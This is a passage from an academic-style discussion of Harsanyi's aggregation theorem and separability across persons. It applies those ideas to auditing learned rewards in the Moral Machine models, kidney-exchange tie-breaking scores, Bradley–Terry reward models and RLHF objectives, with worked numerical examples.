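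One reply is that there is no separate quantity that utility could fail to measure. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, argues that words such as "well-being" do not settle which quantity they refer to, and that Harsanyi has therefore gone as far towards defending utilitarianism "as could coherently be asked". Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the point with her analogy of boxes. We may be able to tell which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice the size" could mean twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume. Broome similarly proposes using Bernoulli's hypothesis to define amounts of welfare.

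The strength of this reply depends on whether welfare can be measured in some other way, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider several candidates. Health economists sometimes ask how many people in one state of health would balance one person in another, but this method adds welfare across people and so assumes what Harsanyi wanted to prove. Asking how many years in one state would balance a year in another assumes that welfare adds up over time. A third method, counting just-noticeable differences in pleasure, implies that a more sensitive person gains more welfare from the same rise in income.

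The most general method compares changes in welfare. If moving from a coconut to an apple is exactly as large an improvement for Ann as moving from an apple to a banana, then the apple is halfway between the other two on her welfare scale. This comparison doesn't involve gambles. Adler favours this method. For anyone who finds such comparisons meaningful, whether utility is a linear function of welfare is a substantive question, and Sen's objection still applies.

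Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also mention an indirect argument for Bernoulli's hypothesis. Together with impartiality, Harsanyi's premises imply that the same attitude to risk in welfare is correct for everyone. If there must be one correct attitude, neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. But they find it incredible that everyone must have the same attitude, and a sceptic could equally treat this implication as evidence against the premises.

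The outcome of this dispute matters little for separability. Sen and Weymark question what quantity is being summed, but a sum of the square roots of people's welfare is as separable as total welfare. Their objection therefore doesn't support the view that the bystander's welfare should affect the comparison.

### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarians face a more direct challenge from the theorem. Giving extra weight to the good of the worse off presupposes amounts of good to weight. If gambles define those amounts, as Broome proposes, the amounts already include any such weighting. Broome and Karsten Klint Jensen both concluded that we should reject the priority view.

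The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that prioritarians have independent grounds for rejecting one premise, the principle of personal good, when prospects are uncertain. They can still accept it when outcomes are certain.

Suppose that welfare has a scale of its own and that Bernoulli's hypothesis is true. A fair coin flip gives two people welfare levels of either (4, 15) or (15, 4). Each person's expected welfare is 9.5, so the flip is better for both than 9 for certain. By the principle of personal good, it is therefore better overall than (9, 9). A prioritarian who adds the square roots of welfare scores (9, 9) at 6 and either result of the flip at 5.87. She knows in advance that the flip will lead to an outcome she considers worse than (9, 9), so she has reason to judge it the worse prospect.

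A prioritarian who accepts Rabinowicz's response must sometimes favour a prospect that is worse for every person. Her judgements remain separable across persons, because she still adds up one term per person when outcomes are certain. But she can no longer use Harsanyi's argument to justify the sum, and would need to support it in another way, for instance with Debreu's theorem.

### People and states of the world

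Expected utility theory is controversial too, and a natural hope is that a weaker theory of risk would leave room for other ways of combining people's welfare. Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, show that several well-known alternatives would not help. They write a prospect as a grid with a row for each person and a column for each state of the world. Prospect A from the earlier coin flip looks like this:

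| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Person 2 | 8 | 15 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 20 |

Their first main condition is that if only one person's row changes, the social ranking follows a fixed ranking of rows for that person, which is a form of the Pareto principle. The second is that if only one state's column changes, the social ranking follows a fixed ranking of columns for that state, which amounts to statewise dominance. They also assume continuity and that a higher number in any cell is an improvement.

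The first two conditions make each row and each column a separable group of cells. The heads column and person 3's row overlap in a single cell. Gorman's theorem then implies that the rest of the heads column, which contains the cells for persons 1 and 2, is also separable. So person 3's level makes no difference to how we should treat the other two when the coin lands heads. Repeating this kind of step shows that every group of cells is separable, and Debreu's theorem then gives a sum with one term per cell.

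If the social ranking of columns is also the same in every state, and the same columns are possible in each, the terms combine into

p₁ × (sum over people in state 1) + p₂ × (sum over people in state 2) + …,

where the weights p act as probabilities. Expected utility theory, which Harsanyi assumed, is now part of the conclusion. Mongin and Pivato point out that most current rivals of the theory satisfy statewise dominance, so moving to one of them and keeping the other conditions leads back to the same sum. Their result also covers many cases in which not every combination of levels is possible, provided that the possible ones form a suitably connected set. That removes part of the worry about Debreu's domain.

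The conclusion is awkward because everyone must use the same probabilities. If Ann thinks heads is more likely and Bob thinks tails is, the conditions cannot all hold. Mongin and Pivato call their finding "ambivalent" because it strengthens Harsanyi's argument but also shows how restrictive his conclusion is.

Gustafsson and colleagues (2023) assume known probabilities but need even less about individuals. They say that one prospect *stochastically dominates* another for a person if, at every welfare level, it gives that person no greater chance of ending up at or below that level, and at some level a smaller chance. This leaves many pairs of prospects unranked, so it doesn't require people to have a complete set of preferences about risk. For a fixed population of at least three people, they combine it with

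- statewise dominance for society,
- a complete and continuous ranking of certain outcomes,
- a *compensation* condition, on which any outcome is exactly as good as one in which everybody except a chosen person is at 0.

The result is an expected sum with one term per person. The main step in the proof is to move welfare around the grid. In this example, the third person always has 0, and for simplicity riskless outcomes are ranked by total welfare. The other two people have (4, 5) if a coin lands heads and (2, 7) if it lands tails.

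1. Rearranging welfare within each state gives (9, 0) for heads and (0, 9) for tails, which is equally good.
2. Moving the second person's 9 from tails to heads leaves that person's chances unchanged. The prospect is now (9, 9) for heads and (0, 0) for tails.
3. Rearranging within heads gives (18, 0), and everyone is still at 0 for tails.

Every prospect reduces in this way to a single number in a single state, so comparing prospects means comparing totals.

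Egalitarians dispute the second step. Gustafsson and colleagues discuss an example from the economist Roger Myerson in which one coin flip gives two people (1, 1) or (0, 0) and another gives them (1, 0) or (0, 1). Each person has the same chances in both flips, so the axioms imply that the flips are equally good. Many people prefer the first because it never leaves one person better off than the other.

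The same paper uses a weaker condition for populations that can vary in size. Suppose that under either prospect, Ann will exist only if the coin lands heads, in which case her welfare will be 1, and Bob will exist for certain.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prospect | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Bob 7 | 4 |
| Second prospect | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Bob 1 | 3 |

The second prospect replaces Bob's even chance of 1 or 7 with an even chance of 1 or 9 and does not affect Ann, yet expected average welfare is higher in the first. The new condition rules out ranking the first higher, because it requires the second to be better. It applies only to people who are certain to exist, and only when a single reshuffling of states, used for all of them, shows that none is worse off. It therefore does not settle Myerson's example, where the reshuffling that matches Ann's levels doesn't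 match Bob's.

Together with five other axioms, the condition yields the expected value of the critical-level sum, in which each person contributes g(w) − g(c). Under that formula, Myerson's two coin flips are equally good, although no single axiom requires this. Gustafsson and colleagues accept that a reader may treat such a theorem as a reason to doubt the axioms rather than a reason to adopt the sum.

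### Average utility as a reward target

Harsanyi's theorem has entered reward model design through the question of how to combine the preferences of users who disagree. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, want a language model's responses to be rewarded in order of their average utility across users. They assume that each user's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with that user's own utilities, and show that fitting one reward to everyone's choices can produce a different ranking. Suppose 70 per cent of users give a response a utility of 1 and the rest give it −4, while everyone gives the alternative 0. The response's average utility is −0.5, but users choose it about 52 per cent of the time, so its fitted reward is positive.

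Their own estimator recovers the right ranking if users' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, but in this example they are not. In simulations with artificial users modelled on real people, the estimator cut disagreement with the average ranking from 12 to 8 per cent.

The case for the average rests on Harsanyi. Aouad and colleagues summarise his axioms, add the assumption that society treats users symmetrically, and conclude that adding up utilities is the only compatible way to measure social welfare. Harsanyi's theorem requires utilities over risky prospects, but they acknowledge in a footnote that theirs are "over deterministic outcomes, rather than stochastic prospects".

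The gap matters because Harsanyi's sum is over utilities that come from gambles, while Bradley-Terry utilities come from how reliably people choose one certain response over another. A user's two scales could rank all responses identically and still have different spacing. In this example, each user's utility for gambles is the square root of the utility that the choices reveal:

| | User 1 | User 2 | Sum |
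|---|---|---|---|
| Response x, from choices | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Response y, from choices | 1 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Response x, from gambles | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Response y, from gambles | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

x ranks higher on the first scale and y ranks higher on the second. Harsanyi's theorem supports only sums on the second scale, which Aouad and colleagues do not measure.

The theorem also doesn't determine how much weight each user gets. Aouad and colleagues assume that random errors are equally large in every user's choices, which fixes a common unit of utility. If one user answers carefully and another is distracted, the careful user's choices will imply larger differences in utility and so carry more weight in the average, even if both care equally about the responses. Treating users symmetrically requires comparing their utilities, and how consistently they answer questions is a doubtful basis for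 the comparison.

Training still applies the utilities to gambles. Users face a lottery when a language model picks its responses at random, and developers train the model to raise the expected reward, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. Maximizing expected reward treats an even chance of a response worth 2 or a response worth 0 as equal to a response worth 1 for certain. Aouad and colleagues show that without the penalty, the ranking of responses is enough to determine which ones the model should give. But a ranking based on averages across users already depends on the spacing of each user's scale, as the example with x and y shows, so removing randomness from the output does not remove that dependence.

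Asking users to choose between gambles over responses would yield the kind of utilities the theorem requires. Even then, the theorem would support a sum over users, and adding up users' utilities does not remove background reversals from their judgements. The theorem bears on separability across the people affected only when the utilities represent how good each outcome is for those people.

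## Auditing rewards that add up values for individual people

A reward that adds up per-person values has separability built in, whatever the training data contain. The sum is visible in the fitted formula of some systems, but in others a second program computes it after training from scores that were learned one person at a time.

### The Moral Machine sum

The Moral Machine was an online experiment that asked people how an autonomous car should act when it must kill one group or another. It collected about forty million decisions, and researchers still use it as a benchmark. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares language models' choices with human preferences from the experiment.

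Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, fitted a sum to the roughly 15 million decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The value of a side is

v = u₁l₁ + u₂l₂ + … + u₂₀l₂₀,

where lᵢ is the number of characters of type i on that side (men, girls, female doctors, dogs and so on) and uᵢ is a value for that type, estimated from the choices by logistic regression. Choices follow the softmax rule, which for two options is the Bradley-Terry model with the two sides' values as rewards. Agrawal and colleagues call this their "Utilitarian" model, but the values only describe choices. Nothing in the fitting makes a girl's value an amount of welfare.

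Under an additive reward, adding a woman to each side does not change the choice probability, because her value cancels in the difference between the two sides. If 70 per cent of participants save a girl over an old woman, exactly 70 per cent must save a girl and a woman over an old woman and a woman. Separability alone requires only that the figure stay above 50 per cent, so it could change to 55 or 95 per cent.

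Log-odds also have to add up across members. If 75 per cent save a over c, and 75 per cent save b over d, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case. The odds of saving a and b over c and d must then be 9 to 1, which means 90 per cent save a and b.

The first example has two women, one on each side, and the car kills one of them either way, so they are not strictly unaffected. Treating them as background assumes that it makes no difference which of them survives. That assumption could fail if, for example, participants take the woman beside the girl to be her mother. A true bystander, such as someone on the pavement who is safe either way, doesn't appear in the formula, and a term for her would cancel anyway. So if the probability changes when lookalikes join both sides, an auditor should check whether participants see the lookalikes as interchangeable before concluding that separability has failed.

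### Terms that belong to the group

A weighted sum can include terms that don't belong to individual people. Agrawal and colleagues also fitted a version with one penalty for a side that the car must swerve to save and another for a side whose pedestrians are crossing illegally. Each penalty applies once to the whole side, however many people are on it. Adding a person to a side that already has people on it changes neither penalty, so the values of people common to both groups being compared still cancel.

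Later versions added terms for the type of dilemma, such as a bonus for the human side when the choice is between humans and animals. With such a term, members shared by both sides no longer cancel. Suppose a man or a woman is worth 1, a dog is worth 0.5, and the bonus is 1. One man scores higher than three dogs, 2 to 1.5. If a woman joins each side, the bonus disappears because the dogs' side is no longer all animals. The dogs and the woman then score higher, 2.5 to 2.

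Logistic regression can fit rewards that are separable across people and rewards that aren't, so the label "linear model" doesn't settle which kind a reward is. A reward is separable if every term that varies with the make-up of the group depends on one person alone. In a neural network, an auditor can look for a step that scores each person separately and then adds the scores. If the code isn't available, the auditor can add the same person to both options and check whether the difference in reward stays the same, repeating this with many different people and groups. If the difference changes but never changes sign, the reward is not a sum over people, though the ranking may still be separable.

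### A kidney exchange and its scores

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that first learned weights and then added them up. In a kidney exchange, patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor trade donors with one another. An algorithm searches for the best set of trades, often using weights chosen by a committee. The researchers wanted to learn the weights from people's moral judgements instead, as a proof of concept. They ran their surveys and simulations between autumn 2016 and summer 2017.

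The researchers first asked 100 online participants which patient attributes an allocation policy morally ought to consider, and which it ought not to. Age had the most support, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though the instructions had used age as an example. Health behaviours such as diet and drug use were next (53 to 5), followed by general health unrelated to kidney disease (44 to 9). The researchers gave each of these three attributes two levels, which produced eight patient profiles.

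A new group of 289 participants then saw all 28 pairs of profiles and chose which patient should receive a single available kidney. This gave 8,092 comparisons. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model in the form

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ),

where the score p is the exponential of the reward r in the formula used so far, so r = ln p. They set the score of the most popular profile to 1.

| Profile | Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Score p | Log-score ln p |
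|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 drink a month | no major problems | 1.000 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | −1.44 |
| 2 | 30 | 5 drinks a day | no major problems | 0.103 | −2.27 |
| 5 | 70 | 1 drink a month | no major problems | 0.070 | −2.66 |
| 4 | 30 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.036 | −3.33 |
| 7 | 70 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.024 | −3.73 |
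| 6 | 70 | 5 drinks a day | no major problems | 0.011 | −4.48 |
| 8 | 70 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 | −5.89 |

The modified algorithm first finds the largest number of patients the exchange can match, counting everyone equally. Then, among the solutions that match that many, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score.

Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties, because their participants had never compared different numbers of patients, such as two with profile 1 against three with profile 2. The restriction was sensible, but it doesn't remove every comparison between groups. Two solutions can match the same number of patients but differ in which ones they match. If they differ in several patients, the algorithm has to add scores across people.

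### Which scale to add on

Suppose the exchange can treat either patients with profiles 1 and 8 or patients with profiles 3 and 2.

| | {1, 8} | {3, 2} | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 1.003 | 0.340 | {1, 8} |
| Sum of log-scores | −5.89 | −3.71 | {3, 2} |

Both rules make the same prediction for every pair of single patients, so the 8,092 comparisons cannot favour one over the other. *On rankings in multiplayer games* (Coyette, Modera and colleagues, 2026) discusses both as ways to extend the Bradley-Terry model from single players to teams. Its own model adds the logarithms of the scores, as the Moral Machine formula does, while an older model by Huang and colleagues adds the scores. If people followed the logarithmic rule, they would choose {3, 2} about 90 per cent of the time, whereas under the other rule they would choose {1, 8} about 75 per cent of the time.

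Each sum is an additive representation of some ordering, so separability doesn't help us choose between them either. The scores reflect how reliably people choose, and Freedman and colleagues note that this need not match moral importance. Participants very rarely passed over profile 1, but that doesn't mean saving such a patient is more than four times as important as saving one with profile 3. Freedman and colleagues also mention taking square roots of the scores. That would keep {1, 8} ahead of {3, 2}, by 1.05 to 0.81, but fourth roots would put {3, 2} ahead, by 1.26 to 1.23.

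Adding the same person to both sides can help to tell the two team models apart. Both models predict that people choose profile 3 over profile 2 about 70 per cent of the time. If a patient with profile 1 joins each side, the prediction stays at 70 per cent in the model that adds log-scores, but falls to 1.236 / (1.236 + 1.103), or about 53 per cent, in the older model, which adds scores. Coyette and colleagues find the same contrast in the equations for fitting the models, where a shared member cancels out in their model but not in the older one. The older model's ranking is completely separable, but a shared member can still change its choice probabilities because its Bradley-Terry reward is the logarithm of a sum over people.

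The exact scores mattered little in the kidney study's simulations. Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times for each algorithm. The original and modified algorithms both matched about 62 per cent of patient-donor pairs. The original matched every profile at about that rate, while the modified one matched profile 1 nearly twice as often as profile 8. Most of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced weights in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the share of each profile matched hardly changed.

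The evenly spaced weights break some ties differently from the original scores. For example, they put {3, 2} ahead of {1, 8} by 1.997 to 1.993. Either such ties were rare in the simulations or their effects averaged out. One explanation is that many ties involve only swapping one patient for another, as in the paper's first example, so only the order of the weights matters. The result is reassuring for tie-breaking in an exchange like the simulated one, but it doesn't extend to systems that use the scores to choose between very different groups, or between groups of different sizes.

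### A constant that one-to-one choices cannot reveal

Adding the same constant k to every log-score changes no prediction about single patients, because it cancels in rᵢ − rⱼ, so every value of k fits the data equally well. But if one group has m members and the other has n, the difference between their totals changes by (m − n)k. Two patients with profile 1 have a total log-score of 0, and three with profile 2 have a total of −6.81. After we add k to each log-score, the totals are 2k and 3k − 6.81, so the larger group has the higher total whenever k is above 6.81.

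Giving profile 1 a score of 1 was only a convention, but it makes every log-score zero or negative. Summing log-scores would then rank treating only a patient with profile 3 (−1.44) above treating that patient and one with profile 2 (−3.71). If profile 8 had the score of 1 instead, k would be 5.89, and treating both patients would rank higher (8.06) than treating only the one with profile 3 (4.45).

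With the constant included, adding a patient raises the total exactly when that patient's original log-score is above −k. So −k acts as a critical level, like the one in the theorem for populations of different sizes, except that nobody chose it and no data support it. The comparisons don't measure the value of leaving someone untreated. In a fixed pool of patients, an additive reward has a term for every patient, treated or not, so treating a patient changes the total by the difference between that patient's term with treatment and without it. Choices about a single kidney can show how this difference varies between patients, but not how large it is for any of them.

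Adding the scores themselves gets rid of the arbitrary constant, because multiplying every score by the same number changes no comparison between groups. But it does so by assuming in advance that an extra patient always helps, since every score is positive. Two patients with profile 1 beat three with profile 2 by 2.00 to 0.31 under any convention. It is better to learn the constant from comparisons between groups of different sizes. The Moral Machine included such comparisons, and an auditor of another model should check whether that model's training data did too.

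The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where the reward for a clip of behaviour is summed over time steps instead of people. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that when people compare clips of equal length, adding a constant to every step's reward does not change the predicted choices, but it can change which behaviour is optimal when tasks vary in length. A large enough positive constant rewards dragging a task out. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests that this may partly explain why researchers so often make every task the same length. One remedy is to treat a finished task as continuing forever with zero reward. The equivalent for patients is to set the value of being left out to zero and learn the value of treatment relative to that.

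### Axioms for choices between two options

A score for one patient can itself be a sum over features such as age and drinking. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, offer axioms meant to justify such a sum. If each feature is instead one person's welfare, their theorem is about separability across people.

Write H(x, y) for the probability that someone chooses x over y, where each option is a list of features. Four of the axioms are:

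- *Complementarity*: H(x, y) = 1 − H(y, x), so the order of presentation doesn't matter.
- *Weak transitivity*: H(x, z) is a continuous function of H(x, y) and H(y, z).
- *Codomain span*: for any option x and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is an option y for which H(x, y) equals that probability.
- *Noninteractive compositionality*: if y′ changes one feature of x, y″ changes another, and y‴ makes both changes, then H(x, y‴) can be computed from H(x, y′) and H(x, y″).

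According to the theorem, the first three axioms imply that H(x, y) = σ(h(x) − h(y)), where h gives each option a number and σ is an increasing S-shaped function. The Bradley-Terry model is the case in which σ is the logistic function. If the fourth axiom also holds, the theorem implies that h is a sum of one term per feature. If the features are people, h would be a reward with one term per person.

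As worded, however, the fourth axiom doesn't imply this. Suppose an option's score p is a sum of terms, one per feature, each term can take any positive value, and people choose x over y with probability p(x) / (p(x) + p(y)). All four axioms hold. If changing one feature multiplies the score by R′ and changing another multiplies it by R″, changing both multiplies it by R′ + R″ − 1, so the joint effect can be computed from the separate ones. But the log-odds don't add up. If each change alone doubles the score, people choose the changed option over the original with odds of 2 to 1. Both changes together triple the score, which gives odds of 3 to 1, or a 75 per cent chance. Adding the log-odds would give 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

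The conclusion also fails for any other sum h. Because h must rank options as p does, and additive terms are unique up to scale and constants, h can only be p rescaled and shifted by a constant. Choices would then depend on the difference between two scores, but they actually depend on the ratio.

The gap is in the last step of a lemma, where Cousins and colleagues appeal to symmetry. They need the two changes' effects on the log-odds to have the same sum when each change is made first as when each is made second. In the example, each change gives odds of 2 to 1 when made first but only 3 to 2 when made second.

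A stronger axiom closes the gap by requiring H(y′, y‴) to equal H(x, y″), so that the second change has the same effect on choices whether or not the first has happened. If the features are people, a change in Ben's situation must then have the same effect on the choice probability whatever Ann's situation is. The Moral Machine sum has this exact cancellation built in. Anyone who wants to derive a per-person reward from these axioms has to defend the stronger one.

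The codomain span axiom also limits where the theorem applies. In the first of the two kidney datasets that Cousins and colleagues analyse, each patient has four features with three levels each. That allows only 81 profiles, so most probabilities can never occur and the axiom fails. It also fails when people's welfare has a maximum and a minimum that bound the reward. Another part of the theorem covers options that can be listed one by one, but it places almost no restriction on choices beyond complementarity.

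Even the original wording of noninteractive compositionality excludes some rules, provided the same method of computing the joint effect applies from every starting point. The rank-weighted sum is one such rule. With a third person at 0, the lower of the other two has weight 2 and the higher has weight 1. From (5, 5), raising either person by 1 adds 1 to the score, and raising both adds 3. From (0, 10), raising the first by 0.5 adds 1 and raising the second by 1 adds 1, but doing both adds only 2. The separate effects are the same in both cases but the joint effects differ, so no single method can compute the joint effect from the separate ones.

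Cousins and colleagues allow for some interaction between features. Their fifth axiom, *conditionally interactive compositionality*, sets aside some condition features and applies the fourth axiom only to changes in the others. The theorem then gives a sum in which each term may also depend on the condition features. Its proof uses the same lemma and needs the same repair.

One participant in the data seemed to care about the years of life a transplant would add only if the patient had no dependents, so the number of dependents acts as a condition feature. Overall, the more flexible models predicted choices about as well as ordinary logistic regression, with about 90 per cent accuracy in both datasets.

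Interactions of this kind occur within one patient, and a reward can include any number of them and still add up across patients. The kidney-exchange scores include them because Freedman and colleagues fitted a separate number for each patient profile. In these scores, skin cancer multiplies a patient's score by anything from 0.24 to 0.35, depending on age and drinking. They also fitted a version with one factor per attribute, in which the factor for cancer is 0.29. This figure assumes that the published column is in order of profile number, because the factors don't multiply correctly in the order printed. The algorithm adds scores across people in both versions.

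If the features are people, a condition feature is a person whose welfare may change how we trade off the others. Such a model can represent a background reversal. In the running example, let the third person be the condition feature, and give each of the other two the term ln(1 + w) when the third is at 0 and w when the third is at 20. Then (8, 8) is better in the first case and (4, 15) in the second, as under the rank-weighted sum. But the designer has to name that person in advance. While the third person's level stays fixed, a fourth person outside the condition set still can't reverse the ranking. If any person's welfare might cause a reversal, everyone has to be in the condition set, and the axiom then places no restriction on how people's situations interact.

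## Auditing rewards learned from comparisons of whole responses

Language-model rewards are rarely sums over people. A neural network takes a prompt and a complete response and returns one number that can depend on everyone the response affects. Developers usually fit that number with the Bradley-Terry formula, which doesn't by itself make the reward separable across those people. The formula can be used with the rank-weighted sum, for example, even though a bystander can reverse how that sum ranks (8, 8) and (4, 15). If such a system still treats bystanders as irrelevant, the cause is the training data, the network's representation of bystanders, or the way training combines rewards.

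### What the Bradley-Terry formula requires

The log-odds that people choose response a over response b are L(a, b) = r(a) − r(b), where r is the learned reward.

- *The reward for an option does not depend on its rival.* The number r(a) is the same whether the alternative is b or c. So L(a, c) − L(b, c) equals r(a) − r(b) for every c, and a has the same advantage over b whichever option we measure them against.
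- *Log-odds add along a chain.* L(a, b) + L(b, c) is r(a) − r(b) + r(b) − r(c), which equals L(a, c). If people choose a over b with odds of 2 to 1, and b over c with odds of 2 to 1, they must choose a over c with odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent of the time.
- *There is one transitive scale.* If people usually choose a over b and b over c, then L(a, b) and L(b, c) are positive. Their sum L(a, c) is positive too, so people usually choose a over c.

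The chain condition is also sufficient, as long as each option in a comparison has some chance of being chosen. For any fixed option o, let r(a) = L(a, o). Then r(a) − r(b) = L(a, o) + L(o, b) = L(a, b), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula therefore restricts how comparisons relate to each other but not the form of r.

A background reversal satisfies the chain condition. Under the rank-weighted sum, raising the third person from 0 to 20 adds 36 to the score when the other two are at (8, 8) and 39 when they are at (4, 15). The difference of 3 turns a lead of 1 for (8, 8) into a deficit of 2. The chain condition allows the two gains to differ, whereas a per-person sum would require them to be equal.

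The formula excludes some judges who ignore people unaffected by the choice. Suppose a judge picks whichever of two options makes the largest loss to any one person smaller. Unaffected people have no influence on her, since they lose nothing either way. She faces A = (4, 6, 8), B = (6, 8, 4) and C = (8, 4, 6). If she picks A over B, the first two people lose 2 units each, but if she picks B, the third person loses 4, so she picks A. For the same reason she picks B over C, and C over A. No reward can reproduce these choices, because r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A) is impossible.

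A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if every member has a consistent ranking. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic case, a Condorcet cycle. One third of people rank A first, B second and C third, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Xiao and colleagues add that transitive preferences may not fit the formula either. For example, if 67 per cent chose A over B and 67 per cent chose B over C, the formula would require about 80 per cent to choose A over C. A share of 70 per cent would not fit, even though there would be no cycle.

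### Backgrounds that never reach the reward

Leaving bystanders out of the comparisons is the simplest way to get a reward that ignores them. If annotators read only about the two affected patients, the reward will reflect whatever they assumed about the rest of the ward. Mentioning a third patient doesn't help if that patient is always at 0, because the rank-weighted sum then fits the data no better than a score that always gives the worse off of the pair a weight of 2 and the better off a weight of 1. The two scores disagree once the third patient is at 20, and which one the network follows there depends on how it extrapolates.

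Information about the background can also disappear inside the network. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies reward models with two parts. An encoder turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a small final layer turns the embedding into a reward. Two responses with the same embedding always get the same reward, even if people consider them very different.

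Suppose that annotators judge by the rank-weighted sum, that the third person is at 0 in half of the comparisons and at 20 in the other half, and that the embedding discards this person's level. Annotators choose (8, 8) about 73 per cent of the time in the first half and 12 per cent in the second. The fitted reward must make the same prediction in both halves, and the best one is the average, about 43 per cent. So it favours (4, 15) even when the third person is at 0. If the third person were at 0 in more than about 62 per cent of comparisons, it would favour (8, 8) whatever the third person's level, so the distribution it favours depends on how the comparisons happened to be sampled.

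Dong and colleagues measure what such a model loses. The training loss penalises inaccurate probabilities, and the excess loss is the amount above what a predictor who knew the true probabilities would incur. They prove that the excess is the sum of two parts:

- the *embedding loss*, which comes from averaging over cases that the embedding merges,
- the *agreement cost*, which comes from fitting one scale of rewards to probabilities that may not obey the chain condition.

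The result is stated for responses to a single prompt, but the algebra also works when the embedding merges different prompts. In the example, the loss is 0.68 with the third person's level discarded and 0.47 with it included. The whole excess of 0.21 is embedding loss, and the agreement cost is zero. Someone who checked only for cycles among the merged cases would find no inconsistency in the data.

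A richer embedding reduces the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with three responses in a Condorcet cycle, each preferred to the next by a two-thirds majority. An embedding that merges two of the responses wrongly predicts an even split between them. If the embedding separates all three, no reward can fit the preferences exactly, because the log-odds around the cycle sum to 3 ln 2 and any reward requires them to sum to zero. In experiments on synthetic preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot dialogues, larger embeddings had lower embedding loss and higher agreement cost. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size.

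None of those data sets concerns distribution among people, but the finding matters for an audit because a developer who chooses the embedding with the lowest average loss could pick one that drops the background, especially if bystanders rarely matter in the data. Reduced agreement would not justify dropping the background when annotators share one ordering with background reversals, because such an ordering creates no cycle.

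An auditor can adapt the earlier test for per-person sums by having a trained model score (8, 8) and (4, 15), each with the third person at 0 and at 20. If the gap between the two rewards is the same in both cases, the individual rewards can help explain why. If neither reward changes, the third person's level was lost or not used. If both change by the same amount, the third person's level affects the reward, but as a term separate from the pair's. Rewards for text also depend on wording, so the auditor should average over several paraphrases and repeat the test with other levels.

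### Linear rewards and their features

Some analyses simplify the final layer to a weighted sum of features. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) show how restrictive this can be in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. If three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can rank them only in ascending or descending order of that feature, which are two of the six possible rankings.

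As with the Moral Machine models, whether a linear reward is separable across people depends on its features. If the features are the three people's welfare levels, with weights θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, the reward for (8, 8) minus the reward for (4, 15) is 4θ₁ − 7θ₂, because the third person's level cancels. If the features are the lowest, middle and highest levels, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, the reward is the rank-weighted sum, and the third person's level can reverse the ranking of (8, 8) and (4, 15).

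Nasipuri and colleagues give an exact test for whether any linear reward fits a set of preferences. For each preference, subtract the features of the rejected option from those of the preferred one. A linear reward fits every preference unless some combination of these differences, with non-negative weights that are not all zero, adds up to zero. In the running example, with welfare levels as features, the differences are

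(8, 8, 0) − (4, 15, 0) = (4, −7, 0)

(4, 15, 20) − (8, 8, 20) = (−4, 7, 0),

and they add up to zero. The reversal itself is the proof that no weights can work.

Their own method adds a separate correction to the linear reward for each response and minimizes the total correction needed to restore the required rankings. Two small corrections would be enough here, for instance raising the rewards of (8, 8, 0) and (4, 15, 20). The corrections can reveal the problem, but they apply only to responses in the training set. A new response gets the linear reward alone, which still ignores the bystander.

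### Averaging over prompts adds up users

Even a reward that depends on everyone in a response can become part of a sum over people during training. Developers usually train the language model to maximise the average of

expected reward − β × KL

over prompts. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's response probabilities for a prompt have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty. According to An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, most implementations use an objective with a penalty of this kind.

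Suppose three users send the same number of prompts, and the reward measures how well a response serves the user who asked. Training could produce a model that gives the first two users rewards of 8 each, or one that gives them 4 and 15, while the third user gets z from either model. Without the penalty, the rewards total 16 + z under the first model and 19 + z under the second, so the objective is higher for the second model whatever the third user gets.

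The annotators' views about distribution among these users don't affect the learned reward, because the annotators compare responses to one prompt at a time. They might all rank the three users' results by the rank-weighted sum if they saw them together, but they never do. A whole-outcome reward can cover everyone affected by a single response, such as the patients in an allocation plan, without covering the users who wrote other prompts.

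Training trades off one user's reward against another's only when improving the responses to some prompts makes the responses to others worse, perhaps because the model has limited capacity or has to use one general style. The average also weights users by how many prompts they send. If the first user sends twice as many as the second, the first two users contribute 24 under (8, 8) and 23 under (4, 15), so the more equal option wins, and the third user's reward still has no influence.

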